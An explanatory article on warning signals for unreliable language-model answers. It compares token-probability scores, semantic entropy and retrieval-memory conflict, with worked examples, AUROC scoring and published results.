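# Disagreement between samples and conflict between retrieved text and memory as warnings of unreliable language model output

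## How a language model answers, and how a warning signal is scored

A large language model is a program that learns how to continue a text by training on a very large body of writing. When people ask these models factual questions, they sometimes get false answers, commonly called hallucinations, in the same fluent tone as true ones. Because readers can't use tone to tell them apart, researchers look for a warning signal, a number computed for each answer that tends to be higher when the answer is wrong. Candidate signals come from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, from asking the same question several times, and from comparing a retrieved document with what the model learned in training.

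Most of this research concerns a single question with a single answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that models increasingly work as agents, which plan, search and call other software over many steps, so an early mistake can carry through to the end. It still makes sense to start with the single answer, because the methods for agents build on it.

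### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text it has written so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The token probability is the probability the model gave to the token that was picked. Multiplying the token probabilities of an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. For example, a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

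If the software always takes the most likely token, the same prompt should give the same text every time, apart from small numerical differences between runs. More often it draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. A higher temperature gives less likely tokens a better chance. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Temperature 0 is shorthand for always taking the most likely token.

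Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the answer, and the same prompt can yield different answers. A sample is one answer drawn at random in this way, and repeated samples are several such answers to the same prompt. Often they differ only in wording ("five o'clock", "5 p.m."), which is harmless. Sometimes they differ in meaning, and one possible cause is contradictory versions of a fact in the training data. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) uses the term intra-memory conflict for cases where such contradictions leave the model unstable.

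### Memory and retrieved text

Suppose someone asks a model what time the town library closes on Saturdays. With no document in the prompt, the model has only its parametric memory, meaning what it can state from training alone. (The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts.) If the training text included an old copy of the library's web page, the model may well answer 4 p.m. But the library changed its closing time to 5 p.m. last month, after training ended.

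Retrieval-augmented generation is the standard remedy. A search fetches the library's current page, and the software places its text in the prompt beside the question before the model answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that this method, unlike further training, leaves the weights unchanged. The old closing time is therefore still in the model's parametric memory, while the new one is in the prompt. This is a context-memory conflict, in which the retrieved text supports one answer and parametric memory supports another. The model may give either answer. Augenstein cites studies in which models often ignored the supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned.

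The type of fact affects what a conflict or disagreement means. Augenstein separates static facts, which have one possible answer, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on the viewpoint. Library hours are temporal, so a conflict between retrieved text and the model's memory may mean only that the hours have changed since training. On a disputable question, two samples can contradict each other without either being clearly wrong.

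### Three kinds of error

The library question can go wrong in ways that look identical to the person reading the answer.

The model may have no usable information about this library and still give a closing time. When asked again, it gives different times, such as 3 p.m., 6 p.m. and noon. These answers are confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary and so change from sample to sample. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links confabulation to training that rewards fluent answers over well-judged refusals.

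Or the model may answer 4 p.m. every time, because the old page was its only source on the subject. This is a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. Stale facts and popular misconceptions can both cause such errors.

Errors can also come from a retrieved document or from the model's use of it. The search may fetch a leaflet with a misprinted closing time, which the model then copies. Or it may fetch the correct page, but the model reports the weekday closing time of 8 p.m. instead of the Saturday one. The first error calls for a better source, and the second for a more careful reading. Examining parametric memory alone would miss both errors.

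### How often current models guess

Better models have not made the problem go away. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Version 1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, puts 3,000 open-answer questions to each model, once each and without tools, so the answers come from parametric memory. The figure of interest is the "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

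incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions when it could have declined, not that half of all its answers were false.

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort (the effort setting controls how much a model reasons before answering). The rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, again at maximum effort.

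A model that knows more may still guess when it does not know the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the test, with 79% of all questions right. Its net score, in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of those it does not get right. In the October comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58% right and a little under 5% wrong, while Claude Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, must get about 65% right and 17% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, about 7% of the answers Carbon gives are false, compared with about 21% for Opus.

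Models have improved since the firm launched the test in November 2025, when all but three were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's previous model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. These older figures are not exactly comparable with the later ones, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. The rate also depends on a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. Because the test asks each question only once, it cannot separate confabulations from self-consistent errors, and it counts both as incorrect.

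### Entropy and the candidate signals

To turn "the samples disagree" into a number, researchers use entropy, a measure of how evenly probability spreads over a set of possibilities. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. If half of the samples give 4 p.m. as the closing time and half give 5 p.m., each half contributes 0.5 × 1 and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities. If the split is 0.9 to 0.1, the common answer contributes 0.9 × 0.152 and the rare one 0.1 × 3.322, for a total of 0.47 bits. When every sample agrees, the entropy is zero. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which change 1 and 0.47 to 0.69 and 0.33 but keep their order.) Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the 0.9 to 0.1 split gives 0.47 bits whether the common answer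 is right or wrong.

Token probability is the signal that needs the least computation. A low value means that the model gave much of its probability to other words at that point. Disagreement across samples is the degree to which repeated samples for one prompt differ in meaning. Its best-known measure is semantic entropy, which is calculated by grouping samples that mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) uses this measure to detect confabulations. The context-memory conflict signal is a mismatch between the answer a retrieved text supports and the answer the model gives without that text.

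These signals have different requirements. Lin and colleagues class token probabilities as a white-box signal, which requires numbers from inside the model, and sampling as a black-box signal, which requires only the text of the answers. Sampling means generating several answers instead of one. A conflict can arise only when there is a document to compare with the model's memory. One could also ask the model how sure it is, but in the agent runs that Lin and colleagues analysed, the stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

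### Scoring a signal

A test of a warning signal starts with a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect signal scores 1.

Here is a made-up example with five answers. The model has answered each question ten times. The samples for each question fall into at most two meanings, and the warning score is the entropy of the split between them.

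| Answer | Split of ten samples | Entropy in bits | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 to 5 | 1.00 | wrong |
| B | 8 to 2 | 0.72 | right |
| C | 9 to 1 | 0.47 | wrong |
| D | 10 to 0 | 0 | right |
| E | 10 to 0 | 0 | right |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. A scores above B, D and E, so three pairs are in the correct order. C scores above D and E but below B, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. If C had been a self-consistent error, with all ten samples agreeing on the wrong answer, its entropy would be zero. It would then score below B and tie with D and E. Each tie counts as half a pair, so the AUROC would drop to 4/6.

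Rejection accuracy is the accuracy on the answers that remain after the system refuses the most doubtful ones, which is closer to what a user would notice. With nothing refused, three of the five answers are right, or 60%. Refusing A raises the accuracy to 75%. Refusing B as well lowers it to 67%, because B was right, and refusing C too raises it to 100% but leaves only two questions answered. Papers often average rejection accuracy over many refusal rates and report it as the area under the curve. Unlike the AUROC, rejection accuracy depends heavily on the model's starting accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time will score about 90% even if the refusals are random, so the figure means little unless the starting accuracy is also reported.

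In practice a signal serves as a trigger, a rule that takes an action, such as retrieving or withholding an answer, when the score passes a threshold. Neither the AUROC nor an average over refusal rates supplies that threshold. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every entropy in the table would move every possible threshold but leave the AUROC at 0.83. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 bits stops one wrong answer and no right ones, while a threshold of 0.4 stops both wrong answers and one right one. Which is better depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with a needless refusal, so a question about a drug dose would get a different threshold from one about a closing time.

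The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how common errors are. A threshold might catch 80% of wrong answers and also flag 20% of right ones. If 21 in 100 answers are false, the share worked out above for Claude Opus 5.5, it flags 168 wrong answers and 158 right ones in every 1,000, so about half of the alarms are genuine. At Gemini 4 Carbon's 7 in 100, it flags 56 wrong answers and 186 right ones, so fewer than one alarm in four is genuine. The AUROC could be the same in both cases. Whoever deploys the signal has to set the threshold using marked answers from the same model and the same kind of question, and check it again when either changes.

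## The case for token probability

Supporters of token probability argue that it requires less extra computation than any other warning sign, because the model already calculates it while writing an answer, and that it often works as well as methods that require more. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) reason in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* that the context leaves only a few plausible next tokens when training supports a fact well, while probability spreads over more tokens when that support is weak.

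Token probability saves time because it needs only one answer. Computing a score from its token probabilities adds almost nothing to the time it takes to write the answer. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 5.28 seconds to generate five samples, and 6.78 seconds when they also compared the samples' meanings to get semantic entropy.

### Scores for a single answer

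Suppose an answer has n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. There are several ways to combine these probabilities into one number. Logarithms in this section are natural.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ |
| Mean log-probability | (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n |
| Minimum token probability | the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ |
| Mean token entropy | (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n |
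| Maximum token entropy | the largest of H₁, …, Hₙ |

Hᵢ is the entropy of the model's whole distribution over tokens at step i, including those it did not write. A low value on any of the first three scores signals unreliable output, as does a high value on either entropy. Many papers report the mean log-probability as perplexity, exp(−mean), which ranks answers in the same order.

The choice matters even for a short answer. Suppose someone asks who designed the town library, and the model writes "The architect of the library was Edith Marlow". If each word is one token, the probabilities might be 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.15 and 0.95. Only "Edith" is doubtful. In another eight-token answer, every token might have a probability of 0.75 because the model could have phrased each part differently while stating the same facts.

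| Score | Doubtful name | Uncertain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | −2.05 | −2.30 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The sum and the mean both rank the harmless answer as more doubtful. A mean of −0.26 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.77, which looks safe because one guess has been averaged with seven predictable words. If the model had answered only "Edith Marlow", the mean would have been −0.97, a typical probability of 0.38. The minimum flags the name in both versions. It also locates the doubt, which is useful for retrieval rules such as FLARE that search when a token's probability is low. But a single unusual preposition can also produce a low minimum, and a longer answer has more chances to contain one.

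Entropy separates cases that look the same by token probability. If "Edith" has probability 0.15 and one rival name has the other 0.85, the entropy at that step is 0.42. If five rivals have 0.17 each, it is 1.79. In the first case, a different name was much more likely, and random sampling happened to pick "Edith". In the second, all six names were about equally likely.

### Dividing by length

Each extra token multiplies the probability of an answer by a number below one. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a four-token answer has a probability of 0.92 and a forty-token answer 0.45, though no word in either is doubtful. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, therefore divided their uncertainty measures by the number of tokens, which is called length normalisation.

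They tested length normalisation on translation and speech recognition, using an ensemble of ten translation models and another of six speech recognisers. They trained the models in each ensemble from different random starting points and averaged their probabilities. They then replaced the outputs with the reference text one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how fast the overall quality rose. On their scale, 0 means that the uncertainty score ordered the outputs no better than chance, and 100 means that it ordered them perfectly. Length normalisation raised the result from 30.7 to 46.6 for English to German translation. For speech recognition, it raised the result from 56.3 to 68.5 on clean recordings of people reading books and from 26.6 to 66.8 on recorded meetings.

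The same experiments also compared probability with entropy. On English to German translation, the score based on the probabilities of the written tokens reached 45.8 and the one based on entropies reached 28.1, with both divided by length. Malinin and Gales explain that entropy also counts words the model did not write, and a sentence usually has many acceptable translations. Probability is therefore the better guide to whether a particular output is wrong.

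As *MARS* (2024) points out, a length-normalised score is not a true probability. Suppose a model has two possible answers, one of a single token and one of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. Normalising leaves the first at 0.5 and raises the second to 0.71, so the total is 1.21. The scores can still rank answers, but a score is not the chance that an answer is right. Normalising also replaces one bias with another, because taking a mean causes the dilution in the library example.

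### Weighting the words that matter

Duan and colleagues tried to keep the mean while preventing unimportant words from outweighing important ones. In one of their examples, the model is asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and answers "density of an object". Only "density" matters, yet "of" contributed a very large share of the uncertainty. In a 13-billion-parameter model's answers to questions about short passages, they found that most tokens had little bearing on the meaning but together accounted for most of the measured uncertainty.

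Their method, Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR), deletes each token in turn and uses a separate, smaller model to measure how similar the shortened answer is to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The relevance of a token is

R = 1 − similarity(answer, answer without the token).

Dividing each R by the total gives weights that add up to one, and the score is the weighted sum of −log p. In the library example, suppose "Edith" and "Marlow" get weights of 0.4 each and the other six words share 0.2. That answer's score rises from 0.26 to 0.78. The answer with uncertain wording stays at 0.29 whatever the weights, so the two answers are now in the right order.

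The measured gain is smaller than the example suggests. Duan and colleagues tested four chat models with 13 or 33 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, generating five samples per question. The average AUROC was 0.644 for the length-normalised score, 0.675 for the plain sum and 0.678 for the version with token weights. Weighting is therefore clearly better than length normalisation but barely better than the plain sum. A second part of the method, which gives more credit to a sample when other samples resemble it, produced a much larger gain, raising the average to 0.727. That part measures disagreement, so most of SAR's success is not evidence for token probability alone.

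### Asking the model about its own answer

Another approach changes the question put to the model rather than the formula for the score. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) have the model answer a question, then show it the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is true or false. The score, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True".

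The method is based on the finding that large models can be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, found that large models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options under letters and the model chose a letter. Each option was then a single token. Without such a list, probability would split between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". P(True) avoids this by turning any open question into a choice between two fixed options.

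With 20 worked examples in the prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model judged its own answers on trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, short programs and predicting the last word of a passage. Keeping only the answers with P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy on all five tasks. Showing the model several of its other samples before asking about one of them improved its judgement further, but required generating those samples. The worked examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones. Models also tended to find their own samples plausible, which biased their judgements.

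### Why the single best answer may be enough

The strongest theoretical defence comes from Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*. They start from scoring rules, which are penalties for a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. The logarithmic rule charges −log p for the outcome that occurs. Its average is the entropy, and estimating that means drawing many samples. The zero-one rule charges nothing if the outcome is the one the forecast ranked highest, and 1 otherwise. Its average is simply

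1 − (probability of the most likely answer).

Suppose the model gives 0.6 to a closing time of 4 p.m., 0.3 to 5 p.m. and 0.1 to 6 p.m. The entropy, calculated from all three probabilities, is 0.90. The zero-one measure is one minus the probability of the most likely answer, or 0.4. Both are legitimate measures of uncertainty, but the zero-one measure requires only that answer and its probability.

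Finding the most likely answer exactly would mean searching every possible text, so Aichberger and colleagues take the most likely token at each step and add up the negative logs of the tokens' probabilities, a score they call G-NLL. In a simulation with a 20-token vocabulary and four-token answers, small enough to compute the exact values, this shortcut was usually accurate, while estimates of entropy from a few samples varied widely. On trivia questions, the log-probability of the answer built from the most likely tokens was a much better warning of unreliable output than that of a randomly drawn answer.

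Their main test covered six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using trivia, elementary mathematics and questions people had typed into Google. The competing methods used ten samples each. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, against 0.707 for the best competitor, a form of semantic entropy that counts samples per meaning cluster. G-NLL came first in 13 of 18 comparisons. It lost all three comparisons on the largest chat model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, by as much as 0.038 when the answers were full sentences.

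### Objections from wording and length

The score for a single wording ignores the other ways of saying the same thing. If a model gives 0.4 to "5 p.m.", 0.35 to "five o'clock" and 0.2 to "17:00", the most likely wording scores only 0.4, although the closing time they all express has a total probability of 0.95. Aichberger and colleagues accept that G-NLL takes no account of meaning, but reply that there are few ways to word an answer when the prompt asks for a short phrase. Their results fit that reply and also show its limits, since G-NLL averages 0.72 on short phrases and 0.62 on full sentences when the same language model grades both. The sampling methods fall by a similar amount, so wording is probably not the only reason for the drop.

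*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that length can distort the grading as well as the score. Researchers often grade an answer by its overlap with a reference answer, using formulas such as ROUGE-L. If the correct reference answer is "Edith Marlow", the eight-word sentence from the library example contains both reference words, but they are only two of its eight words, so ROUGE-L (in its usual F1 form) gives 0.4. With the common threshold of 0.5, this correct answer counts as wrong because it is a full sentence. Sequence log-probability also gives longer answers a worse score. Length therefore makes the score match the grade more closely, whether or not the answers are true, and this raises the AUROC.

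Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores on four models and four sets of questions, using seven ways of grading the answers. When answers were graded by some of the overlap measures, answer length alone was competitive with the other scores as a warning of errors. When a language model did the grading, length ranked last. The language model grades also agreed most closely with human grades for 450 answers.

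This weakens some of the evidence above. Duan and colleagues graded with ROUGE-L at 0.5, which may favour their plain sum over the length-normalised score. Aichberger and colleagues graded short answers in two ways, so their results allow a check. G-NLL averages 0.83 on those answers when they are graded by word overlap and 0.72 when they are graded by a language model. Its lead over the best sampling method shrinks from about 0.02 to about 0.01. Overlap grading therefore seems to have inflated the figures without creating the lead. Some doubt remains because the grader was a Llama 3.1 model, like four of the six models tested. Santilli and colleagues warn that when one model both answers and grades, its grading errors can correlate with its uncertainty.

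### Calibration after post-training

Chat models go through a second stage of training, in which instruction tuning trains them on example requests and responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the responses people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that these steps damage calibration even when accuracy improves. It partly blames benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so that training rewards confident guesses. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compared open models before and after instruction tuning on multiple-choice questions and found that the models were clearly overconfident after tuning, whichever tuning data the developers had used.

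The chat format may contribute to tuned models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of tuning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites an experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as the user's. This bias is a problem for P(True), which depends on a model judging its own answers. Putting the proposed answer in the user's turn might reduce it.

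Several methods can improve the calibration of token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model looked badly calibrated, but that adjusting a single temperature made it fairly well calibrated on several tests. In a choice between two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.95 into 0.76. Label smoothing trains the model to give the target token slightly less than full probability. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that label smoothing lowered calibration error for every combination of model and data tested, with little loss of accuracy. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's token-level confidence as the reward, which improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

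The objection is also weaker than it seems, because the ranking can survive bad calibration. An adjustment like the one above moves the threshold but does not change the AUROC. In Aichberger and colleagues' results, G-NLL has an average AUROC of 0.73 on the three models without instruction tuning and 0.71 on their tuned versions. Nearly all of the drop comes from the 70-billion-parameter model, where the AUROC falls from 0.73 to 0.68. One example is not enough to show whether larger models lose more.

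### Token entropy in 2026, and who can compute it

Villani and colleagues combined the mean and the maximum token entropy, so that one doubtful name can count even in an otherwise easy answer. They collect token entropies from a reference set of answers and let F(x) be the share of them at or below x. Their score is

√(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)).

The reference set can consist of answers already marked correct, or of unmarked answers if most are likely to be right. The experiments covered ten models and eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. The version with unmarked answers had an average rank of 6.3 among 17 methods, compared with 6.2 for the best method, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of semantic entropy and other methods that need several samples.

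Perplexity, the older and simpler score, achieves most of that success on its own. On GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC averaged over the eight sets of questions is 0.678 for the new score and 0.674 for perplexity. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the gain is 0.005. The comparison slightly favors the new score, because the same 500 answers served as both the reference set and the test set. Villani and colleagues also say that the new score performs worse on answers of fewer than ten tokens, which include many factual answers.

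No token score detects an error the model makes with confidence. If the training data were wrong, the entropies can look the same as for a true answer. Malinin and Gales found an extreme case when they gave French sentences to a system built to translate from English. It copied the French words with high probability, and its total uncertainty was lower than on ordinary English input. Reasoning before answering may also create false confidence. If the reasoning has settled on "Edith Marlow", the model is nearly certain to repeat the name in its final answer, even if the name began as a guess. A score computed only on the final answer would miss that initial uncertainty.

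Access to the probabilities is a further limit. The sum, the mean, the minimum and the SAR weights need only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, but entropy needs the whole distribution at each step. Some interfaces return only the k most likely tokens, and an entropy computed from those alone cannot exceed log k, or 3.0 for 20 tokens. Anyone running an open-weight model can read all of these numbers, but users of a commercial model depend on its provider. Villani and colleagues obtained token probabilities from OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o-mini and three versions of GPT-4.1, and note that some providers do not supply them. Without token probabilities, a user can still estimate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question many times and counting the replies, but this loses the main attraction of token probability, which is that it needs little extra computation.

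## The case for disagreement in meaning: semantic entropy as first proposed

A model can assign most of its probability to one meaning but divide it among several wordings, as in the closing-time example. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed adding up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning and then measuring the remaining uncertainty, which they called semantic entropy. It requires several samples per question, so it is worth the extra computation only if it separates right answers from wrong ones better than a token score does.

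### Doubt about wording and doubt about the answer

An image classifier's labels exclude one another, so if it divides its probability between "cat" and "dog", it is uncertain what the picture shows. A language model can divide its probability between answers that mean the same thing, such as "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". It is then certain about the capital, but the entropy of its wordings is as high as if it had divided its probability the same way between two cities.

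Kuhn and colleagues therefore treat "means the same as" as an equivalence relation. Every sentence means the same as itself, the order of comparison makes no difference, and if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A relation with these properties sorts all possible answers into groups that do not overlap. These groups are the meaning clusters. The probability of a meaning is the total probability of all its wordings, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those totals:

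SE = −(p(c₁) log p(c₁) + p(c₂) log p(c₂) + …),

where p(c₁) is the total for the first cluster, p(c₂) for the second, and so on. Logarithms in this section are natural.

### Sampling, clustering and computing the entropy

The procedure starts by sampling one model several times with the same prompt, usually ten times per question in the 2023 experiments. Malinin and Gales had used an ensemble of models, but training several large language models is too expensive for most researchers, so Kuhn and colleagues used a single unmodified model.

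The next step is to group the samples by meaning. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true too. To test for entailment, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a much smaller language model trained to label a pair of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They attached the question to both answers, because "Paris" alone is not a claim and so cannot entail anything. After "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other.

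Two answers share a cluster only if each entails the other. Suppose the samples answer the question of who designed the library with "Edith Marlow" and "Edith Marlow, in 1931". The longer answer entails the shorter, but the shorter does not give the year, so they go into separate clusters. This strictness can cause false alarms. A blog post accompanying *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the 2024 successor, describes a question for which some samples gave a full date and others only the year. The method separated them, which raised the entropy and so indicated uncertainty. The post also describes the opposite mistake, in which the method hid a real disagreement by merging "brain" and "central nervous system" as answers to what encephalitis inflames.

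The clustering program takes the samples one at a time. It compares each with the first member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches. Ten samples need nine comparisons if they all share one meaning and 45 if their meanings all differ. Each comparison runs the small model twice, once in each direction. Kuhn and colleagues consider this a small amount of computation compared with generating the samples.

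Comparing each answer only with the first member of a cluster is safe if two answers that match a third always match each other, but the small model doesn't guarantee this. It might match "5 p.m." with "around five" and "around five" with "4:45", but not "5 p.m." with "4:45". All three answers then join one cluster if "around five" comes first, while "4:45" gets its own if "5 p.m." comes first. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters can depend on the order, but found most groupings clear-cut when they inspected them. They also labelled 300 samples from each of their two question sets by hand, and the small model was correct on 92.7% of one sample and 95.5% of the other.

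The last step is to compute the entropy. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this step with three possible answers to the question about the capital of France.

| Answer | Probability of the wording | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.9, shared with "It's Paris" |
| "It's Paris" | 0.4 | 0.9, shared with "Paris" |
| "London" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The three answers contribute 0.35, 0.37 and 0.23 to the entropy over wordings, for a total of 0.94. The entropy over meanings is 0.33, the sum of 0.9 × 0.105 for Paris and 0.1 × 2.303 for London. If the second answer had been "Rome" instead of "It's Paris", no two answers would have shared a meaning, and both entropies would have been 0.94.

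Entropy by wording equals entropy by meaning plus the average entropy of the wordings within each meaning, which explains the difference between 0.94 and 0.33. The choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris" has an entropy of 0.69 and applies to 90% of answers, so it adds 0.62 (before rounding). Clustering can therefore only lower a score, and it lowers it most for questions whose answers can be phrased in many ways. If this freedom of phrasing were the same for every question, clustering would lower all the scores equally and the AUROC would not change. Semantic entropy should therefore help most where the freedom varies from question to question.

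### The 2023 estimator and its replacement

No one can list every possible answer, so researchers have to estimate semantic entropy from the samples. The formula in the 2023 paper was

SE ≈ −(log p(c₁) + log p(c₂) + …) / (number of clusters).

The formula gives every cluster the same weight, regardless of its probability. For the Paris example, the result is (0.105 + 2.303) / 2, or about 1.20 instead of 0.33. The entropy of two meanings is at most 0.69, so the entropy the formula is meant to estimate cannot be 1.20. The error also reverses the order of the scores.

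| Split between two meanings | Entropy | 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 to 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.31 |

As the model becomes more certain, the entropy falls but the 2023 score rises, provided the rare answer turns up among the samples. At temperature 1, an answer with a probability of 0.1 appears at least once in ten samples about 65% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.01 about 10% of the time. For the 0.9 to 0.1 split, the 2023 score is 1.20 if both answers appear and 0.11 if only Paris does. The score seldom goes wrong this way when the model is most confident, which may help to explain why it worked at all.

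Kuhn and colleagues described the formula as an unbiased Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an average over random draws. Such an average is correct if each meaning appears in it as often as the model produces it. With nine samples for Paris and one for London, the average would be (9 × 0.105 + 2.303) / 10, or 0.33. Averaging over distinct clusters ignores how many samples each cluster contains. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* and called the estimator improper.

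They also inspected the code and found that it summed the probabilities of the sampled wordings without rescaling the sums to add up to one. Suppose all ten samples agree in meaning, and the probabilities of their different wordings add up to 0.2. The score is then −log 0.2, or 1.61, despite the agreement. The 2023 score therefore mixed disagreement with token probability, so its success doesn't show that disagreement alone is a good warning.

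The authors of semantic entropy later replaced the formula. The blog post gives the new one as

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) / (p₁ + p₂ + …),

which yields 0.33 for the Paris example. They report much better results with it, although they maintain that both estimators should have the same expected value. That is true of an average over samples but not of the average over clusters printed in 2023.

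Aichberger and colleagues measured the difference on the same family of models, using ten outputs per question and a corrected estimator that also rescales the probabilities. With the largest model, the AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.831 on trivia questions and from 0.745 to 0.767 on questions about a passage. On TruthfulQA, a set of about 800 questions answered in whole sentences, it rose from 0.438, which is worse than guessing, to 0.864. The correction helped much more with sentences than with short answers, probably because longer answers produce more low-probability clusters, which the unweighted average exaggerates.

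### The original tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from 2022, in four sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. The models had only been pretrained, with no chat tuning. They answered about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, using parametric memory after ten worked examples, and about 8,000 from CoQA, in which the model reads a passage and answers a series of questions about it. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the figures for the 30-billion-parameter model are mainly of historical interest.

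| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked right | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| Distinct meanings in ten samples, right answers | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Distinct meanings in ten samples, wrong answers | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC, length-normalised entropy of wordings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The most direct evidence for the idea is that the model's ten samples contained about twice as many distinct meanings when it got a trivia question wrong as when it got one right. On TriviaQA, the number of meanings alone is a usable warning, with an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA, it does much worse than the entropy, because most questions produced only one or two meanings and the count is the same for a 9 to 1 split as for a 5 to 5 split.

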